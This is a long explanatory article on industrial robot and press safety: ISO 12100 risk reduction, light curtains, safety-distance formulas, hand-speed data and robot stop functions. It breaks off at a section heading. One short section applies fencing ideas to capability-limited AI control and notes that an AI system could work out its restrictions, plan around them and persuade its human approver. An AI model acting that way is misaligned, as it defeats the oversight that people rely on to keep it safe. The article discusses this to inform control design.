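# Industrial safety for machines stronger than their operators, and what it offers AI control

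## What problem does machine safety solve, and how does it go about it?

Machine safety is the branch of engineering that tries to keep machines from injuring the people who operate, clean, program and repair them. The industrial robot is one of its harder cases. It is usually a jointed arm on a fixed base, with a gripper, welding torch or other tool at the end, and it repeats a programmed path quickly and with great force. An operator within its reach cannot hold the arm back and cannot rely on getting out of the way in time. Even a harmless-looking robot that lifts only 3 kilograms can be used in a very dangerous application, according to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the manual that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes for its inspectors.

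Watching a robot arm closely is not enough to keep a worker safe. The arm's movements are predictable as long as the workpieces and surroundings stay the same, but programs often include movements that occur only occasionally, and one program can call another that runs at a different speed. A robot that has stopped may also start again when it receives a signal. In one accident that OSHA describes, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signaled the robot to continue, and the arm resumed its path and struck the worker.

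Experience helps, but it also makes people more confident. OSHA identifies over-familiarity as the most common human error, with people who know an installation well putting themselves in hazardous positions while programming, troubleshooting or maintaining it. Pressure to restart production makes them skip steps.

ISO 12100 is the general standard for machinery design from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. In a draft of the next edition, which has not taken effect, ISO (2025) tells designers to take into account that training, skill and protective equipment are less reliable than proven technical measures. Under the draft, designers may not substitute training for a technical measure that is practicable. The draft also lists lapses that designers must expect, including reflex movements, poor concentration, carelessness and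 taking the path of least resistance.

### Hazards, risks and safeguards

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the current edition of ISO 12100, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. A moving robot arm and a charged capacitor in its control cabinet are both hazards. A hazard injures people only if they come near it, so risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Every machine has some residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place.

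A safeguard is either a guard, which is a physical barrier such as a fence, or a protective device, such as a sensor that stops the machine when it detects a person. The safeguarded space is the area around the machine that the safeguards protect. Its required size depends on where the robot can go, which OSHA describes using three volumes. The maximum space is everything the arm, its tool and the workpiece could reach. The restricted space is the part of the maximum space to which limiting devices, such as mechanical stops, confine the robot, including the distance the arm travels after a device acts. The operating space is the part the robot uses while running its current program. A fence around the operating space alone would protect people only while the program ran correctly. By OSHA's definition, a limiting device works independently of the program, so the boundary it sets holds even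 if the program is faulty.

The safe state is the condition a machine goes into when something goes wrong, usually standstill. Most factory machines can simply stop, unlike an aircraft in flight. But removing the energy is not always safe. If a hydraulic line bursts, for example, the loss of pressure can let a raised arm drop on whoever is under it.

### Risk assessment

Under ISO 12100, designers follow the same sequence for every machine. The designer first sets the machine's limits: what it is for, who will use it, how much room it needs and how long its parts last. The limits also include reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the designer did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. The designer then lists the hazards of every task from installation to scrapping, so that clearing a jam counts as much as normal production. For each hazardous situation,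 the designer estimates the risk and decides whether it needs reducing. After every reduction the designer repeats the sequence, because a new measure can create a hazard of its own. In one accident cited by OSHA, a worker walked into a running robot's space and the back of the arm pinned the worker against a post that the accident report called a "safety pole".

Severity runs from a slight injury to death. Probability depends on how often and for how long people are near the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is, and whether a person could still avoid harm once the event has begun. A person usually has little chance of avoiding a fast arm. In the method that OSHA describes for robots, a team rates severity, exposure and avoidance for each task and looks up the risk level in a matrix. The risk level determines how reliable the safety functions must be. A safety function is any function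 of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury.

Much of risk estimation is judgement. ISO acknowledges in its draft that many applications allow only a qualitative estimate, and advises designers to put their resources into reducing risks instead of estimating them with absolute precision. To guard against underestimating risk, it also requires designers to consider the most severe harm that can realistically occur, even if it is not very likely, and forbids them to treat a clean accident record as a sign of low risk.

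The assessment also limits what behaviour it considers, which matters for any comparison with AI. It covers a worker who props a gate open to save time, because that is predictable, but not illegal misuse or behaviour that nobody could readily predict. The draft makes an exception for cyber threats that could affect safety. ISO 12100 is therefore mainly a method for dealing with wear, error and haste, and offers much less against an intelligent opponent.

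### Three steps, in order

ISO 12100 prescribes three steps for reducing a risk. The first is inherently safe design, which means changing the machine itself to remove or reduce the hazard, without adding any guard or device. A designer can narrow a gap until no finger fits into it, or widen it until a hand can enter safely. The designer can also limit the mass or speed of the moving parts. Where there is a choice, reducing speed is better, because halving the speed *v* cuts the kinetic energy, ½*mv*², to a quarter, while halving the mass *m* only halves it.

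The second step is safeguarding, which uses guards and protective devices, along with complementary measures such as emergency stops, to deal with hazards that design could not reasonably remove. The third step is information for use, which addresses the remaining risks through warnings, operating procedures, training requirements and advice on protective equipment.

The order follows from how the measures fail. Only the first step can eliminate a hazard. ISO argues that features inherent in the machine are likely to keep working, whereas experience has shown that even well-designed safeguards can fail and that people can defeat them. Warnings are weaker still, because they work only if each person reads, remembers and obeys them every time. OSHA says that warnings and training should not be the primary measure where a task's initial risk is medium or higher. It also allows exceptions to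 the ranking. For example, protective gear may be the best available measure against heat.

How strictly designers must follow the order is still in dispute. *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, an article by the risk assessment software maker IBF Solutions, reports that the French Ministry of Labour objected in April 2026 to a new flow chart in the draft. In its view, the chart allows designers to use the notion of "tolerable risk" to get round the prescribed process. Presumably the ministry worries that a designer who finds a risk tolerable once a warning sign is added will never ask whether a different design would have removed it. The next draft kept the chart unchanged.

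### A robot that loads a press

A press shapes sheet metal by closing a die on it. Suppose a worker has been loading the sheets by hand. Giving that job to a robot keeps hands out of the die during normal production. This is a first-step measure, and ISO lists automatic loading under inherently safe design because it keeps people away from the point of operation.

But the robot adds hazards of its own. It can crush someone against the frame of the press, or drop a sheet. People will also still come in when a sheet jams, and ISO warns that automatic feeders can create hazards at such moments. So the designer continues with the first step. A lighter or slower arm may be enough to keep up with the press. The designer can also put lubrication and adjustment points outside the hazard zone. A more reliable gripper improves safety too, because fewer jams give people fewer reasons to go in. None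 of these changes removes the main hazard, because the press has to close with great force to do its job.

That leaves safeguarding. ISO calls for a fixed guard, which comes off only with tools, on the sides where nobody needs to enter during operation. On the side where people go in often, somebody will eventually leave a fixed guard off, so a door with an interlock, which keeps the machinery from running while the door is open, is a better choice. A light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the machinery when something breaks them, may be too. The robot and the press each have a control system, and stopping one doesn't help a person trapped by the other. ISO therefore wants the designer to connect the two only after a thorough study of how every safety function behaves in every operating mode.

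Programming is a special case, since the programmer may have to stand inside the fence with the power on. In the usual arrangement, as OSHA describes it, the robot is in manual mode and moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second. The programmer holds an enabling device, a three-position switch, and the robot moves only while the switch is in the middle position. The robot stops if the programmer lets go of the switch or clenches it, as a frightened person might.

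The third step deals with the remaining risk. Workers get written procedures for clearing jams and for cutting off and locking out the energy before repairs. They also get training, gloves to protect against sharp edges, and warning signs at the door. If a task is still too risky, the designer returns to the first step instead of just adding another sign.

### Who has to do what

Three parties share this work. The manufacturer builds the robot, often without knowing what it will be used for, since the same arm can stack boxes or hold a grinding wheel. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, therefore treats the robot as partly completed machinery in part 1 and covers its use in a complete installation in part 2 (ISO, 2025). The manufacturer has to make the arm itself as safe as possible and supply the information others need to operate and maintain it safely.

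The integrator turns the robot into a working installation by adding the tool, the press, the fence and the controls that connect them. According to OSHA, the integrator must ensure that a written risk assessment exists before the installation goes into service, and must give the results to the employer. Even two identical robots in the same plant need separate assessments, because one may stand next to a wall, where it could trap someone, and the other next to a walkway.

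The employer should write the safety standards into the contract and check that the integrator has met them. The employer is also responsible for training the workers, controlling hazardous energy during maintenance, and making sure the installation stays as safe as it was on the first day. This last duty includes testing how quickly the robot stops and comparing checksums (short numbers computed from the safety settings) to see whether anybody has altered those settings. An employer who integrates a robot without outside help takes on the integrator's duties as well. Most of the burden falls early in the chain, and design comes first among the three steps, because, according to ISO, measures built in at the design stage are usually more effective than those left to the user.

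ISO sorts its machinery standards into three types. Type A standards, such as ISO 12100, give principles for all machines. Type B standards cover a single aspect or kind of safeguard, such as safety distances or interlocks. Type C standards, such as ISO 10218, cover a particular kind of machine and take precedence where they differ from the others. None of these standards is itself law. In the United States, OSHA has no specific standard for robotics, according to its *Robotics* page, so it applies its general rules, such as those on machine guarding and hazardous energy, and industry standards serve as guidance. European law makes the order of the steps binding. Under the EU's new Machinery Regulation, as reproduced by the Italian publisher Certifico, the manufacturer must apply the principles "in the order given", beginning with the elimination of hazards. The regulation replaces the older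 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. A manufacturer who follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirements, but the new edition of ISO 12100 is late. Two drafts failed to win approval, a third appeared in August 2026, and IBF Solutions thinks Europe can do no more for now than adopt the 2010 edition again.

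### The same idea applied to AI

A fence around a robot protects people whatever program the robot is running. Capability-limited AI control tries to provide the same kind of protection by restricting what an AI system can do, so that safety does not depend on the system's goals. These restrictions, called capability limits, may apply to the system's access to data and networks, its tools, its speed or its authority to act without asking. For example, an AI agent that writes software might work on a computer with no internet connection and be unable to install its code until a person approves it. Those restrictions, if they hold, constrain the agent whether its goals are good or bad. Alignment, the other main approach, tries to give the system good goals, and a developer can pursue both.

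The comparison is limited because a robot arm has no model of the fence around it and does not look for gaps, whereas an AI system may be able to work out how its restrictions operate and plan a way around them. It can also talk to the person whose approval it needs. Which principles of machine safety carry over to keeping an AI system safe by limiting what it can do, and which have worked in factories only because the machine could not model its safeguards?

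## How do fences, interlocks and light curtains stop a machine in time?

A fence keeps people away from a machine, while an interlocked door or a light curtain lets them in and stops the machine when they enter. The door or curtain protects them only if the machine stops before they reach the hazard, so a designer has to know how long the machine takes to stop and how fast people move. Machine builders can measure the stopping time, but the hand speed that US rules assume comes from a 1935 experiment on five men.

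### Fixed guards and interlocked doors

A fixed guard, such as a bolted fence panel, has no sensor that could fail, and it works no matter how slowly the machine stops. If it is strong enough, it also stops a workpiece that flies out of a gripper, which a light curtain cannot do. People can still reach over a fence or put their fingers through mesh, so a separate standard, ISO 13857, sets distances between guard and hazard based on the guard's height and the size of its openings. The drawback of a fixed guard is that it makes the machine harder to access.

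An interlocked door makes access easier. In the simplest design, opening the door operates a switch that cuts the signal letting the machine run. Designers prefer switches in which the door itself forces the contacts apart, because a spring may be too weak to separate contacts that have welded together.

If nothing locks the door, a worker can open it while the machine is moving. The machine begins to stop only once the door has opened far enough to operate the switch, and by then a hand may already fit through the gap. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855, the ISO standard on where to put safeguards, has new requirements for interlocked doors, including a way to calculate the width of this gap for one common type of switch. The door has to be far enough from the hazard that someone who opens it and keeps going reaches the hazard after the machine has stopped.

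Guard locking uses a bolt to hold the door shut while the machine is dangerous, so safety doesn't depend on how fast a person moves. The worker presses a button to request entry, the control system stops the machine, and the bolt withdraws only when a sensor confirms standstill or a timer has allowed for the longest possible stop. This suits machines that take a long time to stop, such as those with a heavy flywheel. Usually a spring pushes the bolt into place and electricity withdraws it, so a power cut leaves the door locked while the machine coasts. However, the worker has to wait, and the lock can trap somebody inside, so doors that a person can walk through need a release on the inside.

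### From a broken beam to standstill

On a press that a worker loads by hand, even a door would be too slow, because the worker reaches in every few seconds. A light curtain leaves the opening free. It consists of two posts, one with a column of infrared transmitters and the other with matching receivers. Suppose the worker notices a crooked sheet and reaches for it while the press is closing. The press then stops in five steps:

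1. The hand blocks a beam. The curtain switches its beams on one after another, so up to a full scan may pass before it detects the hand.
2. The curtain switches off its two outputs. Each output carries a voltage as long as light arrives from every beam. Because a missing voltage means "stop", a cut cable or a power failure stops the press too.
3. The controller reacts. It cuts the electricity to the valves that keep compressed air in the clutch. There are two valves, so that the press stops even if one sticks.
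4. The brake acts. The air escapes, the clutch lets go of the flywheel, and springs apply the brake.
5. The ram, the part of the press that moves up and down, comes to rest.

For example, the light curtain might need 15 milliseconds, the controller 25, and the valves, clutch and brake 160, for a total of 0.2 seconds. ISO calls this total the overall system response time. It ends when the machine has reached the intended reduction in risk, which can happen while parts are still moving.

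The sequence depends on the fourth step, which some machines cannot perform. OSHA's *Mechanical Power Presses Update* (2021), a request for information from industry, distinguishes part-revolution presses, which have a brake that can stop them mid-stroke, from full-revolution presses, which always complete a stroke once it has begun. A light curtain on a full-revolution press would detect the hand but could not stop the stroke.

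The curtain can also fail. For instance, an output transistor might short-circuit and keep supplying voltage while a hand blocks the beam. Light curtains used where the risk is high therefore test themselves while they run. The curtain switches each output off for a fraction of a millisecond, too briefly for the controller to treat it as a stop, and checks that the voltage fell. It tests the two outputs at different moments so that it can also detect a short circuit between their cables. If a test fails, the curtain switches both outputs off and keeps them off. The controller similarly checks the valves before it allows the next stroke.

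### Resolution, and ways around the beams

The resolution of a light curtain is the size of the smallest object it reliably detects anywhere in its field, and depends mainly on the spacing of the beams. A curtain with a resolution of 14 millimetres can detect a finger, and one with a resolution of 30 millimetres can detect a hand. Coarser curtains detect only an arm or a body, so a person can reach further through them before they react.

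*3D detection zone* (2026), from DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's accident insurers, applies ISO 13855 to cameras and laser scanners that monitor a volume instead of a plane. For a resolution *d* between 40 and 55 millimetres, the designer must assume that an arm gets 12(*d* − 40) + 208 millimetres through. At 55 millimetres, where the device typically detects the arm from the elbow upwards, the distance is 388 millimetres, about the length of a forearm and outstretched hand. At 70 millimetres, the device no longer detects an arm reliably, and the distance rises to 850 millimetres.

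People can also go over or under the beams. The previous edition of ISO 13855 allowed the lowest beam to be up to 300 millimetres above the floor and did not really account for someone reaching underneath, according to an interview in the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation. The new edition adds a distance for reaching under the beams. It also lowers the limit to 200 millimetres for devices that only have to detect a whole body, and DGUV reports that 300 is now acceptable in industry only if the risk assessment supports it.

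### Muting and reset

A light curtain sometimes has to let material through without stopping the machine, such as pallets that a conveyor carries into a robot's safeguarded space. Muting allows this by suspending the curtain automatically for a short time. In a typical arrangement, two extra beams cross each other near the curtain. A pallet is wide enough to block both at almost the same moment, while a person walking through normally blocks one and then the other. The control system mutes the curtain only for the first pattern and restores it once the pallet has passed. A person could still slip in beside a pallet, so designers make the opening only slightly wider than the load. Presses use a simpler form of muting, which suspends the curtain during the upstroke, when the die is opening.

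Restarting is harder to get right than stopping, because a light curtain detects people only while they are crossing it. If the robot restarted as soon as the beams were clear, somebody who had walked through could still be inside. ISO calls this situation whole body access and requires extra measures against an unexpected restart, usually a manual reset. The machine stays stopped until somebody presses a button, which only makes it ready for a separate start command.

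The reset button belongs outside the safeguarded space, where the whole space is visible. It must also be out of reach from inside, or a worker could lean out and press it, perhaps with a colleague still behind the robot. ISO classes a reset button as a control that takes deliberate human action and can immediately increase the risk. Under the new ISO 13855, the designer has to calculate how far a person inside could reach over, through, around or under the safeguard towards the button, and use the largest distance. The alternative is to detect people inside directly, for instance with a pressure-sensitive floor.

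The case for a manual reset is weaker where nobody can get completely inside the guarded area. In 1976 OSHA let Interlake Stamping, a company in Ohio, try presses in which the light curtain started each stroke as soon as the operator's hands were clear. OSHA reports that productivity rose by 30 percent and that no worker was injured in this mode in 26 years. OSHA legalised the method in 1988 on condition that an approved outside body check each installation, but no organisation ever applied for approval to do the checks. Interlake removed its system in 2013, and OSHA knows of no other plant that uses one. One company's record is weak evidence about safety in general, but it is consistent with the reasoning behind the manual reset, which protects people the curtain can no longer detect.

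### Calculating the safety distance

If a machine needs *T* seconds to stop and a hand approaches at speed *K*, the hand covers *K* × *T* in the meantime. A light curtain closer to the hazard than that is too close. The distance also has to allow for how far a hand gets through the curtain before the curtain reacts, and for errors in the equipment. Together these give the ISO 13855:2024 formula, which the German manufacturer of safety equipment Pilz explains in Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*:

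S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

- *S* is the separation distance, ISO's term for the safety distance, in millimetres. It runs from the safeguard to the nearest hazard and may not be less than 100.
- *K* is the approach speed of the body or part of the body, in millimetres per second.
- *T* is the overall system response time, in seconds. Whoever measures it takes the highest of ten measurements. Whoever calculates it adds up the response time of the safety equipment, the time the machine needs to stop and a tolerance.
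- *DDS* is the reaching distance, or how far part of the body can get past the safeguard before it reacts. The designer considers reaching over, through and under, and uses the largest value.
- *Z* is a supplement that depends on the application. It covers such things as measurement errors, reflections and brakes that lose force.

*K* is 2000 for a hand or arm and 1600 for a walking person. The designer first calculates *S* with 2000. If the result is above 500 millimetres, the designer may recalculate with 1600, but the new result may not fall below 500. This rule makes sense if an arm is fast only over a short distance and a longer approach means moving the whole body.

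If both supplements are zero, a machine that stops in 0.2 seconds needs a distance of 2000 × 0.2 = 400 millimetres. For a machine that stops in 0.4 seconds, the same calculation gives 800 millimetres. Because that is more than 500, the designer may use 1600 × 0.4 = 640 millimetres instead. For a stopping time of 0.28 seconds, the first calculation gives 560 millimetres and the second gives 448, which the designer must raise to 500.

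In practice the supplements can be larger than *K* × *T*. DGUV gives the example of a camera system above a robot. A walking speed of 1600 millimetres per second and a response time of 0.3 seconds give a distance of 480 millimetres. Adding 50 millimetres for errors in locating the person, and the supplements for a sensor resolution of 55 millimetres, brings the total to 973 millimetres. At a resolution of 70 millimetres, the total is 1450 millimetres. The slightly finer resolution saves almost half a metre of floor, more than the designer would gain by keeping the coarser sensor and making the robot stop instantly.

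All this applies to a hazard that stays in one place. ISO 13855 adds a term for a hazard that moves towards the person, as a mobile robot may.

### The American formula

OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, an online guide, gives a shorter formula for light curtains on mechanical presses:

Ds = 63 inches per second × Ts

The speed of 63 inches per second equals ISO's walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. For a stopping time of 0.2 seconds, the formula gives a distance of 12.6 inches (320 millimetres), a fifth less than ISO 13855 gives. For 0.4 seconds, both formulas give 640 millimetres.

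The American figure can be lower still, because *Ts* covers only the stopping time of the press and leaves out the response times of the curtain and the controller. In the earlier example, the press accounts for 0.16 of the 0.2 seconds, so the required distance falls to about 256 millimetres. OSHA acknowledges that its formula omits several factors that a designer must consider. It points to the press standard of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which includes every response time in the chain, allows for variation in the brake, and adds a distance for the curtain's resolution.

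On a full-revolution press, the same hand-speed constant determines how far the buttons must be from the die. The operator starts the stroke by pressing two buttons at once, one with each hand. Nothing can stop the ram once the stroke starts, so the buttons must be far enough away that the die closes before a hand can reach it. The clutch can engage only at certain points of the flywheel's turn. If there is only one such point, OSHA assumes the die takes one and a half revolutions to close after the buttons are pressed. At 125 strokes per minute, that takes 0.72 seconds, so the buttons must be at least 1.15 metres away. With ten engaging points, it takes 0.29 seconds, and 46 centimetres is enough.

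### Is 1.6 metres per second fast enough?

The American constant comes from presses of this kind. Garnett, Davis and colleagues, in *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications* (2018), trace it to a German experiment that Löbl published in 1935. Operators of the time started a press with two levers, and nobody knew how far from the die the levers had to be. Löbl had five men push a lever, let go and touch a plate where the die would be, and timed them with an oscillograph. In 79 trials the fastest hand averaged 1.58 metres per second. Löbl rounded this up to 1.6 and considered it about the human limit. OSHA put the figure into its press rule in 1974.

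Later experiments found that some workers move their hands faster than the hand-speed constant assumes. In 1987 Pizatella and Moll tested 60 industrial workers, most of whom had operated presses. Their average speed was 1.34 metres per second, which is below the constant, but workers under 30 could exceed 2.0. That year the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the US government's research body for the field, warned employers that the constant did not protect everyone. *Safe Distance for Machinery Actuators* (Jensen and Stobbe, 2016) found that hand speed isn't constant but changes with the height and distance of the buttons.

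Garnett and colleagues repeated the test with motion-capture cameras. Thirty men and thirty women aged 19 to 30 reached as fast as they could from a button to a target on a wooden mock-up of a press. From buttons at waist height, the 95th percentile speed, which only one person in twenty exceeds, was 1.51 metres per second, so the constant was adequate. From buttons at shoulder height it was 2.83 metres per second, and the constant would have protected fewer than one in ten people. The recordings suggest that the reach from waist height is slower because the hand has to move back and turn before it can go forward, whereas from shoulder height it drops straight towards the target.

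Neither result applies directly to a light curtain, where the hand doesn't start from a button and may already be at full speed when it breaks the beam. For such reaches, Garnett (2017), in *Revisiting the OSHA Hand Speed Constant*, a thesis at Auburn University, found that a constant of between 3.5 and 3.9 metres per second would protect 95 percent of people aged 20 to 30. For a machine that takes 0.2 seconds to stop, the different speeds lead to these distances, before any supplements:

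| Assumed speed | Where it comes from | Distance for 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s | OSHA, after Löbl's experiment | 320 mm |
| 2.0 m/s | ISO, for hands and arms | 400 mm |
| 2.83 m/s | Garnett and colleagues, from shoulder-height buttons | about 565 mm |
| 3.5 to 3.9 m/s | Garnett, unconstrained reach | 700 to 780 mm |

With the curtain at ISO's distance of 400 millimetres, a hand moving at 3.5 metres per second would arrive after 0.11 seconds, 0.09 seconds before the machine stopped. The calculation is less suitable for much longer stopping times. For a stopping time of 0.4 seconds, it would give a distance of at least 1.4 metres, which is longer than an arm, so a reaching speed no longer describes how the person approaches.

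The students had practised the movement and knew the mock-up could not hurt them, so they may have moved faster than somebody at a real press. The experiments therefore don't show that one in twenty young workers will beat a light curtain. But the published percentiles use each student's average over three attempts, and using the fastest attempt instead raises the figure for the upper buttons to 3.12 metres per second. The constant is probably high enough for most reaches, but it is clearly not an upper limit on hand speed, which is how Löbl understood it.

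A larger constant would also have drawbacks. Garnett and colleagues point out that longer distances slow loading, and that standards bodies usually aim to protect 95 percent of workers because protecting everyone can be very expensive. A bigger detection zone also stops the machine more often when nobody is in danger, and DGUV warns that unwanted stops tempt people to bypass the device.

### What regulators have done since

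The November 2024 edition of ISO 13855 kept the official speeds of 1600 and 2000 mm/s. In a note, ISO describes them as "time tested and proven in practical experience". In the United States, ANSI reaffirmed its 2019 general standard on safeguarding in December 2024, according to a standards expert interviewed in *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), published by the sensor manufacturer SICK.

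In 2021, OSHA asked industry whether it should bring its 1971 press rule closer to the current ANSI standard. After weighing the answers, it plans only to remove the requirement to send OSHA a special report on press injuries, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026). The agency considers these reports a burden that does little to reduce injuries.

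Practical experience is a reasonable argument for the old assumed hand speeds, but it depends on good accident data, and the American data are poor. OSHA received reports of 204 press accidents from 2007 to 2015, but it never verified them and believes they may undercount. The general injury statistics do not separate mechanical presses from other kinds. The OSHA reports do record which safeguard the press had and what caused the accident, which is the information needed to find out whether hands are reaching the danger point before light curtains stop the press. If OSHA goes ahead with its plan, it will stop collecting these reports.

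### When the distance holds

The safety distance protects people only if the designer knows the stopping time and the approach speed, or at least an upper limit for each. The stopping time is easier to determine, although it changes as brakes wear. OSHA requires a measuring device for setting the distance and says employers can use it later to check that the press still stops as quickly. The ANSI formula also includes a time allowance for a brake monitor, which detects stops that take too long.

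Nobody can test the approach speed in the same way, because it depends on who comes near the machine. Standards writers have to infer it from samples of people and from experience, and then limit what the standard covers. ISO 13855 covers people aged 14 and over who walk or reach. It expressly excludes running, jumping and falling, so the calculation doesn't cover a worker who trips and falls through a light curtain, even if the distance is correct.

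When a designer cannot put an upper limit on the speed, a longer distance may not help, and it is better to choose a safeguard that does not depend on speed. In its 1987 warning, the institute advised employers to consider fixed guards for operators whose hands moved faster than the hand-speed constant.

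## How can a robot stay powered while a person is near?

Cutting a robot's power stops it, but this can wear the brakes, and somebody has to restart the robot. The wear and restarts add up if a worker approaches every few minutes. The robot can instead keep its motors energised if a safety function holds it at a standstill, keeps it far enough from the person to stop in time, or limits it to a low speed under the person's direct control. The person's safety then depends on the sensors and control systems working correctly, rather than on the motors having no power.

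### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories according to when the motors lose their power.

In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power immediately. They can then no longer slow the machine, so it coasts to a stop, according to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a glossary from a maker of motor drives. A robot arm usually has mechanical brakes in its joints, which clamp when the power goes. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category*, a page from a robot manual, warns that category 0 stops wear the brakes and may shorten the robot's life, and advises against them unless they are unavoidable.

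In a category 1 stop, the motors brake the arm, and the power goes off once the arm has stopped. The robot maker Universal Robots explains that the arm stays on its programmed path while it slows down, which makes it easier to predict where it will stop. A category 2 stop begins the same way, but the power stays on and the safety control system monitors whether the arm stays where it stopped.

Schneider Electric points out that even a category 0 stop can leave the drive's supply voltage on, because the drive only has to stop producing torque. Stopping the torque helps prevent an unintended start, but it does not make the machine safe to repair.

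Stops also differ in what triggers them. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button, because something has gone wrong, while a safeguard such as a light curtain triggers a protective stop automatically. According to a glossary from the OPC Foundation, an industry body for data exchange between machines, ISO 10218 defines a protective stop as one that keeps the program logic so the robot can restart easily. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, but a protective stop may also be category 2.

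The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 sets a default performance level for each of these functions, graded from a to e, with e the most reliable. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists level d for the protective stop and level c for the emergency stop. The protective stop has the higher level because workers may rely on it dozens of times a shift, while the emergency stop is a backup for when other measures have failed. The new edition also requires a normal stop for uses such as ending a shift, which must not make the robot drop its load. This is partly so that workers don't misuse the emergency stop.

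### The safety-rated monitored stop

Suppose a worker brings a tray of parts to a robot every ten minutes. A laser scanner detects the worker's legs at the edge of the safeguarded space and signals the safety controller. The motors brake the arm to a standstill and hold it there against gravity. Once the arm has stopped, a safety function monitors it for movement. If the arm moves, the function cuts the power and the mechanical brakes clamp. The scanner keeps monitoring the space, and once nobody is inside, the robot continues its program without anyone pressing a button.

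A robot can stay powered near a person by using a safety-rated monitored stop, which is a category 2 stop with continued detection of people. In SEW-Eurodrive's *SS2-t*, a version of the function for motor drives, position monitoring begins only after a set delay, which gives the motor time to slow down. If the motor failed to brake, the function would not cut the torque until the delay had run out, so a designer calculating a safety distance has to allow for the whole delay.

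The automatic restart depends heavily on the sensors because it skips the manual reset that a light curtain usually needs. OSHA accepts an automatic restart after a monitored stop only if the system can assure that no workers are in the space, so the sensors have to cover all of it. In the accident with the cleaned reflector, the robot restarted on a signal from a light beam while the worker was standing within the robot's reach.

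Industry wants the monitored stop because work resumes sooner and because contactors, the heavy switches that cut the power, wear less. But with the power on, a fault in a drive can still move the arm, and the safety function reacts only after the movement has begun. Suppose a fault accelerates the arm at 5 metres per second squared, and the safety system takes 0.1 seconds to detect this and apply the brakes. By then the arm has moved 25 millimetres and is travelling at half a metre per second, and it will go further before the brakes stop it. That movement could injure a hand between the gripper and a steel fixture, though it would not harm somebody standing a metre away.

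### A new name and a smaller role

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of the editions, shows that ISO renamed this stop and moved it within the standard in 2025. The 2011 edition listed the safety-rated monitored stop as one of four methods for people and robots to work together. The 2025 edition calls it "monitored standstill". Part 2 groups it with the general safety functions, along with speed monitoring and the restart interlock, and lists only three methods for collaborative applications: hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. Part 1, for robot manufacturers, has the same arrangement and lists monitored standstill under "other safety functions" (ISO, 2025).

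The change is sensible because a stopped robot can do little work with a person. OSHA's manual follows the older edition but already says employers must combine the monitored stop with at least one of the other methods.

ISO has also dropped the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application can be validated as collaborative. Applications of the same kind can carry different risks, and ISO contrasts handling a hot metal bolt with handling a box of paper tissues. The United States has adopted the new edition as R15.06-2025, according to *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* (van der Hoeven, 2025). The EU listed the ISO edition in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions, so following it now carries the legal presumption of conformity.

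### Speed and separation monitoring

A monitored standstill interrupts the work whenever somebody is in the space. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot may keep moving as long as it could still stop before reaching the person. In a simple version that OSHA describes, the robot slows down when sensors detect a person in an outer zone and stops when the person enters an inner one. Other systems track the person and adjust the speed continuously. OSHA notes that whenever safety depends on a low speed, a safety function has to monitor that the robot does not exceed it.

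The sensors and the computer that evaluates them usually form a separate observer system in the robot's workcell, as Marvel and Norcross describe in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The system has to compare the actual distance with a protective separation distance. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification of 2016, and Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO has since moved it into a binding annex of ISO 10218-2. For fixed speeds it is:

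Sp = vh × (Tr + Ts) + vr × Tr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- *vh* × (*Tr* + *Ts*) is how far the person walks at speed *vh* while the system reacts (*Tr*) and the robot stops (*Ts*).
- *vr* × *Tr* is how far the robot travels at speed *vr* before it begins to brake.
- *Ss* is the robot's stopping distance once it brakes.
- *C* is the intrusion distance, or how far a part of the body can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
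- *Zd* and *Zr* are margins for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

For example, a person might walk towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the robot stops in another 0.3 seconds, and the margins *C*, *Zd* and *Zr* total 0.2 metres. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres before the robot stops. The robot covers 0.1 metres before it brakes. At constant deceleration, its average speed while braking is half its initial speed, so it covers another 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 metres. The required distance is 0.64 + 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 metres.

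More than half of that distance is the person's own walking. A slower robot needs less room mainly because it stops sooner, which leaves the person less time to approach. If the robot always brakes at the same rate, the distances are:

| Robot speed | Stopping time | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.075 s | 0.51 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.69 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.3 s | 1.09 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.6 s | 2.12 m |

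A controller can also use the rule in reverse and calculate the highest safe speed for the current distance *S*, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. If *a* is the robot's deceleration and *C* now stands for all the margins together, solving the formula for the robot's speed gives:

vmax = √(vh² + (a × Tr)² + 2a × (S − C)) − a × Tr − vh

In the example, *a* is 3.33 metres per second squared. When the person is 0.8 metres away, the robot may move towards them at up to 0.65 metres per second. The permitted speed falls to zero at 0.36 metres, because the person could cover the remaining distance while the system was still reacting.

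### What the distance depends on

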